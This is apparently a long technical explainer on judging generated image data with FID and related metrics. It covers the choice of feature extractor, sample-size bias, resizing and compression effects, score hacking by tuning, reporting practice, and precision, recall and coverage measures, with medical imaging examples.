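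The next direction mixed brightness, weather and indoor or outdoor setting. Along it, the averages matched, but the generated images had only 0.56 times the variance of the real ones. This part of an evaluation should look for this kind of loss of variety, which contributed about half a point to an FID of 14.6.

### Why better images can have a worse score

Taking more steps to remove the noise from an image reduces a diffusion model's numerical error. When Lee and Kim raised the number of steps from 15 to 50, the images scored better on ImageReward, a model trained to predict human preferences, but their FID got worse.

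They generated eight sets with different numbers of steps and tracked each direction's share. The composition direction accounted for 66% of the rise in FID, and the next two directions for 3% and 2%. With more steps, the average generated image moved further towards simple compositions, from 0.58 to 0.69 standard deviations away from the COCO average. Most of the remaining directions changed very little individually. Together, the leading 440 or so directions accounted for 162% of the net rise, and small improvements along the others cancelled the excess.

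The name "composition simplicity" is less certain than the 66% figure. The top direction is almost identical to the difference between the two means, so any large difference in average content would have appeared in it. When Lee and Kim measured the composition concept directly, without fitting it to that direction, it accounted for 10.9% of the FID and about two fifths of the rise. They found a similar leading direction with DINOv2 features, which makes it less likely that the result is specific to Inception-v3.

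They repeated the experiment with six reference sets, each compared with images generated from its own captions:

| Reference set | Contents | FID as steps increased |
|---|---|---|
| COCO, Flickr30K, ImageNet | Captioned scenes and objects | Worsened |
| MJHQ30K | Images chosen for their appearance | Almost unchanged |
| CelebA-HQ, FFHQ | Faces | Improved |

In all six comparisons, extra steps moved the average generated image in a similar direction in feature space, away from the average COCO photograph and towards the average portrait. The same change to the generator therefore worsened the FID against one reference set and improved it against the other. The captions also differed, so the reference sets may not explain all of the contrast. In an earlier study of six datasets, *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* (2026), Lee and Byeonghyun Pak found that as images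 improve, the FID tends to improve too if the reference data is tightly concentrated, but can worsen if the data is more dispersed.

### What the breakdown adds

With a breakdown like this, a hospital could tell whether a high FID comes from a difference in brightness, which it could correct, or from tumours that vary too little in size, which would require changing the generator. The hospital could also ignore directions irrelevant to the task. It would need descriptions suited to its own images, because Lee and Kim's 24 concepts are photographic, and even for photographs they explained only some of the directions well. The method also uses only the means and covariances, so in the first worked example, where the generated values never match the real ones, it would find a distance of zero in every direction.

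Lee and Kim's protein study shows how much breaking a score down by direction can change its interpretation. Proteins fold into coils called helices and flat structures called sheets, and generators tend to make too many helices. Other researchers had introduced a protein version of the FID to detect this, and attributed part of the gap between real and generated proteins to missing sheets. Lee and Kim compared 467 structures from a recent generator with 4,943 real ones. Although 58% of the generated structures had no sheets, the direction that separates helices from sheets accounted for only 5.5% of the distance. A single direction related to how regular the structures were accounted for 66%. A developer could therefore lower the score considerably by making the generator's helices less regular, without making it produce more sheets.

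## Choosing the feature extractor

No score computed from a network's features can distinguish two images that produce the same features. The network therefore limits which faults a score can detect. The usual choice is still Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier.

### What recognition networks discard

A network that recognises objects should give the same label to a sharp photograph of a dog and a slightly blurred one, so training encourages it to ignore such differences. Jia, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* that this makes its features a poor basis for judging images, because people do notice texture, sharpness and small local errors. They also use information theory to argue that features computed from an image can't contain more information about its quality than the image itself does. But that is true of every feature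 extractor, and it doesn't show how much information a particular network loses.

*The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2022) points out that ImageNet classifiers decide mainly by texture rather than shape. A classifier keeps the texture that separates its classes, such as the difference between fur and feathers, but training doesn't reward it for keeping the rest.

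Inception-v3 also loses information about where things are. Its last pooling layer takes 2,048 numbers for each cell of an 8 × 8 grid laid over the image and averages each number over the 64 cells. If a small lesion raises one number by 6.4 in a single cell and changes nothing else, the pooled feature rises by only 0.1, even if the lesion is in an anatomically impossible place. In real images, each cell also reflects its surroundings, but small and misplaced details still tend to get lost. According to Jia and colleagues, scores that use CLIP or DINOv2 have the same weakness because they too reduce each image to a single list of numbers.

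The choice of feature extractor matters most when the downstream task depends on fine detail. A model that outlines cell nuclei needs training images with sharp edges, and one that looks for tiny calcium deposits in mammograms needs images with specks that fill only a few pixels. Generated images could get these details wrong and still have a good FID.

Jia and colleagues propose using a network trained to reconstruct images, because reconstruction requires it to preserve their appearance. The network turns each image into 128 codes from a vocabulary of 4,096. Their score compares how often each code, and each pair of neighbouring codes, occurs in the real and generated sets. It agreed with human ratings better than feature-based scores did.

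### How ImageNet classes affect the FID

Inception-v3 computes its raw score for each class by multiplying the features used for the FID by a matrix and adding a constant. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues investigated how much the features' closeness to these class scores affects the FID.

They first looked for the parts of an image that most influence the FID. They took the features of 49,999 generated portraits, added one more portrait, and traced its effect on the FID back to regions of that image. The most influential regions were mostly outside the face. ImageNet has no class for faces or people, and the regions matched the object to which Inception-v3 assigned the highest probability, such as a bow tie or a seat belt.

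Researchers tried to lower the FID without improving the generator. For each of five datasets, they counted how many of 50,000 real images Inception-v3 assigned to each class. They then generated images and discarded any whose class was already full, until the two sets had the same class counts. This lowered the FID by between 8.4% and 11.3%. When they computed the distance with features from CLIP, which wasn't trained on ImageNet labels, it fell by only 0.3% to 2.1%.

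In a second experiment, the researchers generated 250,000 candidate images, weighted them to make the FID as low as possible, and drew 50,000 with those weights as probabilities. The FID fell by between 42% and 72%, and for portraits it went from 5.30 to 1.78. Such a drop would normally count as a major advance, but visible flaws were about as common among the images with the highest weights as among those with the lowest. The CLIP-based distance fell by 4% to 11%, so the selection may have improved the sets slightly. The Kernel Inception Distance was just as misleading as the FID for this selection.

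Filtering generated images to improve the FID before releasing them is a weaker version of this experiment. Training can also favor the FID by accident. Projected FastGAN is a GAN whose discriminator includes a network pretrained on ImageNet. On portraits, it had about the same FID as StyleGAN2, a well-known GAN, but its faces were more distorted and its CLIP-based distance was much worse. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues suspect that the pretrained network taught the generator to reproduce features that matter to ImageNet classifiers.

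They still consider the FID dependable for following a single training run or comparing settings of one generator, based on personal communication with people who had trained over 10,000 generative models. It is less dependable for comparing generators with different designs or training methods, which a buyer of synthetic data usually has to do.

### Human judgements of realism

In *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) report the largest comparison of extractors with human judgement. They generated 100,000 images with each of 41 models trained on four datasets (CIFAR-10, ImageNet, portraits and bedrooms). Over 1,000 paid participants made 207,000 judgements of whether an image was real or generated, and a model did well if people often mistook its images for real ones.

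Outside CIFAR-10, no common metric calculated with Inception-v3 correlated strongly with these human judgements. People judged images from diffusion models the most realistic on every dataset except the portraits, where diffusion models did about as well as GANs, but FID often ranked GANs higher. Replacing Inception-v3 with MAE (a network trained by filling in hidden parts of images), DINOv2 or a large version of CLIP brought the rankings much closer to the human ones. Changing the distance formula without changing the network made little difference.

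SwAV, a network trained without labels, and a smaller version of CLIP both did poorly. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues used that same version of CLIP for their check. A report should therefore give an extractor's exact version as well as its name.

The networks also responded to different parts of an image. When Stein and colleagues mapped the influential regions, CLIP concentrated on a few main objects, such as the eyes and lips in a portrait. They suggest this is because captions rarely describe texture. MAE responded widely to textures and shapes. DINOv2 responded to the main objects and the overall structure, which is why they recommended it. Someone generating images of fabric defects might reasonably prefer a network more like MAE.

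For each model, the team used the version and settings with the lowest FID. This probably narrowed the range of FIDs in the comparison, which would weaken any correlation. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether the FID can separate good models from very bad ones. The narrower range doesn't explain why other networks did better on the same images.

The experiment tested only realism. Participants judged single images, so they could not notice missing classes, repetitive images or copies of the training data, and nobody trained a classifier on the images. Stein and colleagues separately checked ImageNet models for lost variety. One diffusion model had a setting that made its images more convincing but less varied within each class. Its DINOv2-based distance got worse at this setting, as it should, but was still among the stronger scores. Stein and colleagues concluded that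 the metric emphasises fidelity more than diversity. That is a reason to be careful when using it to judge training data.

### Extractors trained on medical images

If ImageNet classes suit portraits badly, they probably suit tissue slides and X-rays even worse. Many researchers have therefore switched to networks trained on medical images, as Nishankar and colleagues did when they measured the coverage of generated brain scans. *Fréchet Radiomic Distance (FRD)* (2024) replaces the trained network with radiomic features, which are formulas that radiology researchers designed to describe properties such as the entropy of an image's brightness values. These are easier to interpret than a network's features because a person can look up what each one measures.

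Training the feature extractor on medical images doesn't guarantee a better metric. In *Feature Extraction for Generative Medical Imaging Evaluation*, Woodland, Castelo and colleagues (2023) trained 16 GANs, four each on chest X-rays, liver CT, brain MRI and heart MRI. They calculated Fréchet distances with seven networks trained on ImageNet and four trained on RadImageNet, a collection of 1.35 million annotated CT, MRI and ultrasound images. Five specialists with medical degrees tried to tell real images from generated ones, and three radiologists ranked the chest X-ray models.

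The ImageNet networks ranked the four chest X-ray models in the same order as the radiologists did. One RadImageNet network ranked first a model that, according to a thoracic radiologist, produced several images with obviously distorted anatomy. On liver CT, one model's images fooled the specialists most often (34%, against 10% to 24% for the others), but the RadImageNet networks ranked that model among the worst. RadImageNet includes about 300,000 CT scans, so a lack of CT training data can't be the reason.

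These results are a good reason not to assume that a medical network is better, but they are weaker evidence that any ImageNet network is good. Woodland and colleagues describe the SwAV-based distance as significantly correlated with the specialists' ratings, but the correlation was 0.475 with a p-value of 0.064, which misses the 0.05 threshold they had set. Each specialist saw only ten generated images per model. As in the study by Stein and colleagues, the images were judged on realism, so a network that agreed with the specialists could still be poor at predicting how useful the images are for training.

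They also object to extractors that developers train privately on their own data, because the developer is then building the measure used to judge its own generator, and outsiders can't reproduce the score.

In *HistoFID*, Bhat, Lalwani and colleagues (July 2026) compared Inception-v3 with five networks trained on pathology images. They split one collection of breast tissue images into two halves of 25,000 and measured the distance between them. The result was 5.9 with Phikon-v2 and 175.2 with Virchow2. The images were the same, so the thirty-fold difference reflects only the scale of each network's features. A raw distance is meaningless without the name of the network, and distances from different networks can't be compared directly.

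Their remedy is to divide each distance by the distance between two halves of the real data, measured with the same network and the same number of images. A ratio of 1 means the generated images are no further from the real ones than the two halves are from each other. The networks then agreed much better when the compared images came from the same collection, but this is nearly automatic because both numbers in the ratio measure the same thing. When the images came from different collections, the spread across networks fell by 58%.

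The table gives the ratios from Bhat and colleagues' comparison of their own slides with slides from a public cancer archive, along with the response to blurring. The blur column is scaled separately for each network, from 0 for the least disruptive of 25 changes to the images to 1 for the most disruptive.

| Network | Ratio between the two collections | Response to blur |
|---|---|---|
| CONCH | 17.4 | 0.22 |
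| Phikon-v2 | 16.6 | 0.03 |
| Inception-v3 | 16.3 | 0.42 |
| UNI2-h | 7.8 | 0.06 |
| Virchow2 | 7.6 | 0.03 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 7.3 | 0.13 |

Three of the pathology networks responded about half as strongly as Inception-v3 to the difference between collections. This may help with diagnosis, which should not depend on which laboratory stained the slide, but it can make a generator that gets the staining wrong look better than it should. Relative to other changes, blur affected most of the pathology networks far less than it affected Inception-v3, so a pathology network might be a worse choice for a hospital that needs sharp nuclei.

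Bhat and colleagues also conclude that the choice of network can change which generator scores better, but their results support this only weakly. CytoSyn had a better ratio than PixCell-256 with five of the six networks. The network mostly affected the size of the gap, which was large with CONCH (1.42 against 2.52) and small with Inception-v3 and Phikon-v2. The two generators also ran under different conditions, since only PixCell-256 received information about the image it was meant to produce.

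### Generators tuned to the score

Developers have always tuned generators to the FID indirectly, by keeping the settings with the lowest score. Lee, Pak and colleagues (2025), in *Tortoise and Hare Guidance*, show what this can do to single images. Their method speeds up text-to-image diffusion models and has a setting that controls how strongly the caption steers the image. They tried five values:

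| Caption boost | FID (lower is better) | ImageReward (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 13.81 | 0.094 |
| 1.05 | 13.99 | 0.105 |
| 1.10 | 14.23 | 0.116 |
| 1.15 | 14.47 | 0.126 |
| 1.20 | 14.73 | 0.135 |

The two scores rank the settings in opposite orders, so a developer who chose by FID would get the images with the lowest predicted human preference. Those images may still be better for training a classifier, even if they are plainer, because stronger steering usually makes images less varied.

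Until recently, using a Fréchet distance directly as a training objective seemed impractical. The distance is a smooth function of the images, so it is possible in principle to calculate how each of the generator's parameters should change to reduce it. But a reliable estimate needs tens of thousands of images, and tracing the calculation back through all of them at every training step takes too much memory. In April 2026, Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, solved this by separating the images that estimate the distance from the images that drive the update:

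1. The generator makes a batch of 1,024 images, and a fixed network extracts their features.
2. The features join a store of about 50,000 from recent batches, and the oldest ones drop out. A cheaper version keeps only running averages of the mean and the second moments.
3. The method calculates the Fréchet distance between this larger set and the real data.
4. It adjusts the generator to reduce the distance, treating all the images except the newest batch as fixed.

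Estimating the distance from the batch alone made a small generator's FID worse, from 3.31 to 3.84. With the store of 50,000, the FID fell to 0.89, and with running averages to 0.81. The best result on ImageNet was 0.72. The FID of 50,000 real photographs from ImageNet's validation set against the training set is 1.68. A generator with a lower FID than that matches the means and covariances of the training set's Inception features more closely than those real photographs do. In a preference study, however, people still preferred real photographs to the best generator, which had an FID of 0.77.

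Yang and colleagues then tuned the same small generator with a different network each time, and measured every version with all the networks. The figures below are each version's distance from the training set divided by the distance of real validation photographs, so 1 means the two are equally close. SigLIP, like CLIP, learned to match images with captions. No version in the table was tuned with CLIP.

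| Network used for tuning | Inception-v3 | DINOv2 | MAE | SigLIP | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.98 | 10.13 | 13.81 | 31.03 | 23.30 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.48 | 7.52 | 8.51 | 26.02 | 21.07 |
| DINOv2 | 2.91 | 2.11 | 10.88 | 16.92 | 15.83 |
| MAE | 3.83 | 5.30 | 1.11 | 14.44 | 13.19 |
| SigLIP | 4.60 | 4.27 | 9.09 | 3.61 | 10.84 |

Each version did best on the network used to tune it. Tuning on Inception-v3 cut the Inception ratio by about three quarters but the CLIP ratio by only a tenth. Tuning on any of the other three networks made the Inception ratio worse but improved the CLIP ratio by a third or more. Yang and colleagues found that the objects in the images from these three versions were better formed. Choosing by FID alone would therefore have selected the wrong generator, the one tuned on Inception-v3.

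Gao, Zhou and colleagues coined the term "Fréchet hacking" in *AdvFD* (August 2026) for cases where the distance being optimised keeps improving while image quality, or the distance measured with other networks, stalls or gets worse. They demonstrated it by adding the same noise pattern to every image from a fixed generator and adjusting the pattern to lower the FID. The FID improved from 3.31 to 2.56, even though the noise was plainly visible. In a generator being tuned on Inception features, they also found that the Inception ratio improved by 29.4% between steps 50,000 and 75,000 while the CLIP ratio worsened by 8.5%.

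Their method adds a network that keeps learning during tuning. This network learns to detect the remaining differences between real and generated images, and the generator learns to remove them. On one large generator, tuning with three fixed networks had lowered the FID from 1.97 to 0.75 and the average ratio on three held-out networks from 9.07 to 4.44. The new method lowered these to 0.72 and 2.93. The ratio improved much more than the FID, but as measured by the held-out networks, the generated images were still almost three times as far from the training set as real photographs.

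### Reporting a second extractor

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues recommend confirming any improvement in FID with a network that was not trained on ImageNet classes. Given the work on tuning, the second network should also have played no part in making the generated data. That rules out any network used as a training objective, inside a discriminator, to choose settings or to filter images. Gao and colleagues' held-out networks are a borderline case, because the team reported scores from them when comparing versions of its method, and anyone who picks a version by such a score has started tuning to it.

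The second network should also be trained differently from the first. ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier, would have been little help in Kynkäänniemi and colleagues' first experiment, where the distance computed with its features fell by up to 10.5% although the images were no better. A quick test before choosing a network is to damage real images in a way that would harm the task, for example by blurring the nuclei, and check that their distance from undamaged images is clearly larger than the distance between two undamaged halves of the real data.

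Two networks can still agree and both be misleading. The studies described here compared extractors with human judgements of realism or with each other, not with how well a downstream model performed. Using a second network also doesn't remove the influence of the reference set. In *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, Lee and Pak repeated their six-dataset test with DINOv2. The density of the reference images in feature space explained 71% of the variation between datasets in how the distance changed with extra steps with Inception-v3, and 83% with DINOv2. These percentages are rough because there were only six datasets, but the effect appeared with both networks.

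## Choosing the sample size, image processing and reference set

Two teams can score the same generator with the same network and still report very different FIDs, because the result also depends on how many images they use, how their software resizes and stores them, and which real images they choose as the reference set.

### Why small samples raise the FID

An FID calculated from a limited number of images is too high on average. In *Demystifying MMD GANs*, Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues (2018) compared images from the training and test sets of CIFAR-10. Both sets come from the same source, so the distance should be close to zero, but with 10,000 images from each the FID was still about 8.1.

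The excess arises because the formula squares sampling errors. The mean of a random sample is sometimes too high and sometimes too low, and these errors cancel out over many samples, but their squares don't because they are never negative. For a perfect generator and a single normally distributed feature with a variance of 1, the average FID of N generated images is about 1.5/N if the reference set is large enough to count as exact. This is negligible at 50,000 images.

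With 2,048 features, the covariance matrix has 2,098,176 distinct entries, and small errors in estimating them add up. If the features were uncorrelated and each had a variance of 1, Chen and colleagues' formulas would give an excess FID of about 21 with 50,000 images, nearly all of it from the covariance. Real Inception features vary less and many are correlated, so the real excess is smaller. Chen and colleagues measured it for seven ImageNet generators, using an estimate from 300,000 images as the true value. The excess averaged 3.59 with 10,000 images and 0.63 with 50,000. For comparison, Yang and colleagues' best ImageNet generator had a total FID of 0.72.

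### Why a ranking can flip

The excess is roughly K/N, where N is the number of images and K depends on both the generator and the network. Scoring two generators with the same number of images therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison.

Bińkowski and colleagues prove, using a single feature, that FID's sample-size bias can rank two generators in the wrong order. The real data has a standard deviation of 1. One generator matches the real data perfectly, and the other has a standard deviation of 0.9. Their true FIDs are 0 and 0.01, but with ten samples the average measured FIDs are 0.155 and 0.140, so the worse generator scores better on average. In this example the bias grows with the spread of the generated data, which favours generators with too little variety. They also built an example with 2,048 features in which 50,000 samples reliably gave the wrong order. Repeated estimates agreed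 closely, so error bars would not have revealed the mistake.

Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, found that the FID ranking of two real GANs, with the same architecture but trained separately, changed with the sample size. Comparing generators at a fixed sample size is still sound when the gap is large, although the paper concludes that nobody should do it. In Chen and colleagues' measurements, the excess at 50,000 images had a standard deviation of only 0.03 across the seven generators, so a gap of a whole point between two such models is safe, but a gap of a few hundredths is not. All seven were strong models of the same dataset, however, and the excess could differ more for a generator that has lost much of its variety.

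### Correcting the excess

Chong and Forsyth's correction uses the fact that the FID is nearly a straight line when plotted against 1/N:

1. Generate 50,000 images and extract their features.
2. Calculate the FID for 15 random subsets, with sizes evenly spaced between 5,000 and 50,000.
3. Plot each FID against 1/N and fit a straight line.
4. Read the value of the line where 1/N is zero, which corresponds to an unlimited number of images.

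For example, if the FID is 6.0 with 10,000 images and 4.5 with 20,000, halving 1/N has lowered it by 1.5. Reducing 1/N to zero would lower it by another 1.5, to 3.0. Chong and Forsyth used 50,000 images to predict the FID at 100,000, and their predictions were close to the measured values.

In October 2026, Chen and colleagues calculated how many images each method needs for a given accuracy. Increasing the number of features from 512 to 2,048 multiplies the number of images needed by up to 16 for the ordinary FID, up to 8 for Chong and Forsyth's extrapolation, and 4 for a new method, Relative Taylor Debiasing (RTD). Chen and colleagues prove that no method can improve on RTD's rate. RTD treats the effect of errors in the covariance as a sum of squares, cubes and higher powers. It estimates each power by multiplying results from separate batches of images, because their random errors are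 independent and don't build up as a squared error does. The proofs assume that the features are Gaussian and that the reference statistics are known exactly.

They then tested the methods on ImageNet with Inception features. The table gives the average error against the estimate from 300,000 images. VALE₂ is their improved extrapolation, which fits a curve instead of a line and gives less weight to the noisier small subsets.

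| Method | 10,000 images | 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary FID | 3.59 | 0.63 |
| Chong and Forsyth's extrapolation | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| VALE₂ | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| RTD | 101.59 | 0.08 |

With VALE₂, a developer could match the accuracy of the older extrapolation using a fifth as many generated images. RTD is the most accurate method at 50,000 images but is useless at 10,000. None of these methods helps when real images are scarce, because generating more images doesn't improve the estimate of the real covariance.

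### Scores for a single class or subgroup

FID is especially unreliable for a single rare class, because the class seldom has more images than the 2,048 features FID uses. The features of 40 tumour scans vary in at most 39 directions, so their estimated variance is zero in all the others. Two sets of 40 real scans would appear to vary in largely different directions, so the FID between them would be large even if they came from the same hospital.

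Unequal class sizes also distort comparisons of FID between classes. If two classes are equally varied but one has 5,000 images and the other 500, the finite sample inflates the smaller class's FID by roughly ten times as much. A table of per-class FIDs may therefore rank the classes by how rare they are. Chong and Forsyth's extrapolation can't correct this, because its smallest subsets already have 5,000 images.

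Using the same number of images for every class helps, as does reporting the distance between two real sets of that size, which Bhat and colleagues do. The Inception FID between their two halves of 25,000 tissue images was 8.5, so a generator with a raw score of 10 against that collection would be doing very well. A network with 512 features also helps, because its covariance matrix has a sixteenth as many entries as Inception's. If a class has only 40 real scans, its FID isn't worth reporting.

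### Kernel scores: KID and CMMD

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) avoids estimating a covariance matrix. It uses a kernel, k, which is a function that measures how similar two lists of features are. For real images x and generated images y:

MMD² = average of k(x, x′) + average of k(y, y′) − 2 × average of k(x, y)

The first average is over pairs of different real images, the second over pairs of different generated images, and the third over pairs with one of each. If both sets come from the same distribution, the three averages differ only by chance and the result is close to zero. Leaving out the comparison of each image with itself makes the estimate unbiased, meaning it is right on average at any sample size. A single estimate can fall below zero, and always does when the generated set is an exact copy of the real set. *AtteConDA* (2026) therefore incorrectly states that zero means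 the two samples match.

Bińkowski and colleagues calculate the KID as the MMD² of Inception features with the kernel (x·y/d + 1)³, where x·y is the sum of the products of matching features and d is the number of features. The KID does not assume that the features are Gaussian, and its estimate is unbiased. In their CIFAR-10 comparison, it was essentially zero with only 2,000 images. Because the kernel is cubic, the KID compares only means, covariances and skewness. In the earlier example, where real values are −1 or +1 and generated values are −2, 0 or +2, the KID and the FID are both zero.

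The KID is also noisy. Bińkowski and colleagues averaged it over 100 subsets of 1,000 images, and Chong and Forsyth suggest that few researchers adopted it because of its variance. Nishankar and colleagues nevertheless consider it far more reliable than the FID at the sample sizes typical of medical imaging. For a small class, a KID reported with its spread across subsets is better than an FID, but if the spread is wide, the comparison is inconclusive. The KID still relies on Inception-v3, so it misses whatever that network ignores.

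CMMD, which Jayasumana and colleagues proposed, replaces the network with CLIP and the kernel with a Gaussian, exp(−D²/2σ²), where D is the distance between two images' features and the bandwidth σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. With unlimited data, MMD with a Gaussian kernel is zero only if the feature distributions are identical. In the example that the KID misses, a bandwidth of 1 gives an MMD² of about 0.15.

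The usual settings, which *Retrieval-Seeded Diffusion for Semantic Flow Models* (2026) also uses, are a bandwidth of 10 and a final multiplication by 1,000. That bandwidth may weaken the advantage. If the software scales CLIP features to length 1, as is common, the features of any two images are at most 2 apart, and the kernel ranges only from 0.98 to 1. Over that range it is almost linear in D², so the score responds mainly to the difference between the two means and hardly at all to lost variety. *Diversify Diffusion with Temperature Sampling and Variance-Corrective Time Shifting* (2026), which presents a method for making images more varied, treats CMMD as only a partial reference because the score worsens when the method succeeds. The team has an interest in defending its method, but the kernel's narrow range makes the complaint plausible. CMMD also uses CLIP, which was trained on natural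 images, and Nishankar and colleagues regard this as its main weakness for radiology.

### Resizing and compression

Inception-v3 takes images of 299 × 299 pixels, so the software must first resize images of any other size. The more an image shrinks, the more of its original pixels each new pixel should average over. Some common libraries always average over the same small number, which skips pixels and leaves jagged edges.

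Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021), in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, measured how the resizing method affects FID on portraits of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels. They resized the same real photographs once with the PIL library, which averages pixels properly, and once with PyTorch's default method, which doesn't. The FID between the two versions was 4.36. StyleGAN2's portraits scored 2.98 when both sets went through PIL, and 7.45 when the real ones went through PIL and the generated ones through PyTorch. Such a mismatch can easily happen when a team downloads reference statistics that someone else calculated. Using PyTorch for both sets gave 2.75, so scores from different resizing methods aren't comparable even when each method is used consistently.

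File format also affects the FID. Saving real portraits as JPEG files at quality 75, PIL's default, gave them an FID of about 21 against the uncompressed originals, though they looked the same. Compression can also make a generator's score misleadingly good. For a generator trained on church photographs that were already JPEG files, compressing the generated images improved the FID from 4.00 to 3.48. Resizing and compression changed the KID as well, because they alter the features from which both metrics are computed.

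A network trained on medical images doesn't solve this. Bhat and colleagues scored 25 changes to tissue images on a 0-to-1 scale. Heavy JPEG compression scored 0.25 with Inception-v3 and between 0.47 and 1.00 with four of the five pathology networks. If a hospital stores its real scans as JPEG files and its generated ones uncompressed, the metric may reflect the difference in file format.

### Training images, held-out images and deployment data

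Parmar and colleagues describe the FID as a measure of how well a generator mimics its training distribution, and many researchers use the training set as the reference. A generator that copied the training images would then score close to zero. Against held-out images, it would score the same as the real training images, so neither reference exposes copying. A held-out set does give a sensible target, though, which is the score that real images get. In Bińkowski and colleagues' experiments, for instance, real test photographs of bedrooms had an FID of 2.49. In medicine, the held-out images should come from different patients, since two slices of the same brain are nearly identical.

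The reference set should also resemble the data that the downstream system will process. Bhat and colleagues' own slides were so far from the public cancer archive that a generator that reproduced the archive perfectly would score poorly against them, and one that scored well against the archive might be of little use to the team. Standard methods for correcting stain colour barely reduced the distance, because the collections also differed in tissue content and types of stain. At least one of the pathology networks had also trained on the archive, which is another drawback of using it as a reference.

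The variety of the reference set affects how closely the FID tracks precision and recall. In *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, Lee and Pak varied the number of steps in a diffusion model and measured how closely the FID followed precision (the share of generated images that lie close to real ones) and recall. With celebrity portraits as the reference, precision explained 95% of the variation in FID and recall explained 0.1%. With ImageNet, precision explained 69% and recall 95%. Each percentage comes from eight settings of one generator, so the contrast matters more than the exact values. A hospital whose scans all come from one scanner and show one organ may have a reference set more like the portraits, in which case an improving FID would be little evidence of better coverage.

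Lee and Pak recommend concentrated reference sets such as portraits, which may suit developers who want a stable benchmark. Someone judging data for a particular task should choose the reference set to match the task, even if that makes the score harder to interpret.

### What to state with a score

Chance also affects FID. Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026), in *The FID Lottery*, trained the same image generator 25 times with different random seeds and scored ten sets of images from each copy. The copies' average FIDs ranged from 33.75 to 35.42. Retraining moved the score 3.2 times as much as drawing new images from the same copy, so error bars from resampling one model leave out most of the uncertainty. Dufour and colleagues advise treating gaps below about 1.3% as inconclusive. That threshold is lenient, because 1.3% is the standard deviation of one run, and the difference between two runs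 has a standard deviation of about 1.8%. Variation from retraining matters when comparing methods, but only variation between samples matters to a buyer with a finished dataset.

Generator settings can affect FID far more than chance does. When Dufour and colleagues tuned the guidance, which controls how strongly the class label steers each image, the average FID of the same 25 copies fell from 34.74 to 7.42.

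Two scores are comparable only if these details match, so a report needs to state them:

- the metric, the software that calculated it, and the exact version of the network, along with the subset size for KID or the bandwidth and multiplier for CMMD
- the number of generated and real images, overall and for each class, and any extrapolation
- the reference set, which part of it the team used, its class proportions, and whether the generator trained on it
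- the original image size, the resizing method and library, and the file format and compression quality of both sets
- the generator's guidance and number of steps, and any filtering of its output
- the number of training runs and of image sets drawn from each, with the spread of the scores

If two reports differ on any of these points, or leave one out, it is safest to get both sets of images and score them again with the same software.

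## Measuring how much of the real data is covered

Two generators can have the same FID for opposite reasons, because swapping the real and generated images leaves the FID unchanged. In the earlier one-feature example, a generator that dropped one of two equally common kinds of tumour had an FID of 2. If the two sets were swapped, the generator would be inventing a second kind of tumour, and the FID would still be 2. The hospital could filter out the invented tumours, but filtering can't restore a kind that the generator never makes.

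KID and CMMD are symmetric too. In *The Fault in Our Metrics*, Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues (2026) compared BigGAN, an older GAN, with IMM, a newer generator that can make an image in one step. On ImageNet, BigGAN had the better FID (6.67 against 8.11), but its recall, which measures coverage, was 0.06, against 0.38 for IMM.

### Precision, recall, density and the coverage metric

In 2019, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues proposed the usual way to separate the two faults, and Naeem and colleagues revised it a year later. Both methods start by drawing a sphere around every real image in feature space. The radius is the distance to that image's k-th nearest neighbour among the other real images, where k is a small number such as 3 or 5. The spheres are small where real images lie close together and large where they are sparse, and together they approximate the support of the real data. Generated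 images get spheres in the same way, from their distances to one another.

For N real images and M generated images, the four scores are:

- Precision = (number of generated images inside at least one real sphere) / M
- Density = (number of real spheres that contain each generated image, added up over all generated images) / (k × M)
- Recall = (number of real images inside at least one generated sphere) / N
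- Coverage metric = (number of real spheres that contain at least one generated image) / N

Precision and density measure fidelity, while recall and the coverage metric measure how much of the real data is covered. Density can exceed 1, but the other three can't. Only recall uses spheres around generated images.

### A worked example

Suppose the real data is 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, k is 1, and the generator produces 1.5 five times.

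1. The points 0, 1, 2 and 3 each have a neighbour at distance 1, so their spheres have radius 1. The nearest neighbour of 10 is 3, so its sphere has radius 7. On a line, the spheres are the intervals −1 to 1, 0 to 2, 1 to 3, 2 to 4, and 3 to 17.
2. The value 1.5 lies inside the intervals 0 to 2 and 1 to 3. All five generated points are therefore inside a real sphere, and precision is 1.
3. Each generated point lies in two spheres, which makes ten in total. Dividing by k × M = 5 gives a density of 2.0.
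4. Two of the five real spheres contain a generated point, so the coverage metric is 0.4.
5. Each generated point has another at distance zero, so the generated spheres have no radius and contain no real points. Recall is 0.

Precision is perfect even though the generator produces the same output every time. Coverage captures most of the loss but still understates it, because a single distinct value covers two real points.

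### How outliers distort the scores

The real point at 10 is an outlier, and its sphere covers the range from 3 to 17, which is mostly empty. The table shows what happens when some or all of the generated points move.

| Generated points | Precision | Density | Coverage metric | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five at 1.5 | 1 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Five at 6 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Four at 1.5, one at 20 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

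The five points at 6 are far from any real data, but they have perfect precision because they fall inside the outlier's sphere. Density was meant to fix this by making a point inside one stray sphere count for less than a point inside several. That works only if k is larger than 1. With k = 2, the density of the points at 6 falls to 0.5, but their precision is still 1.

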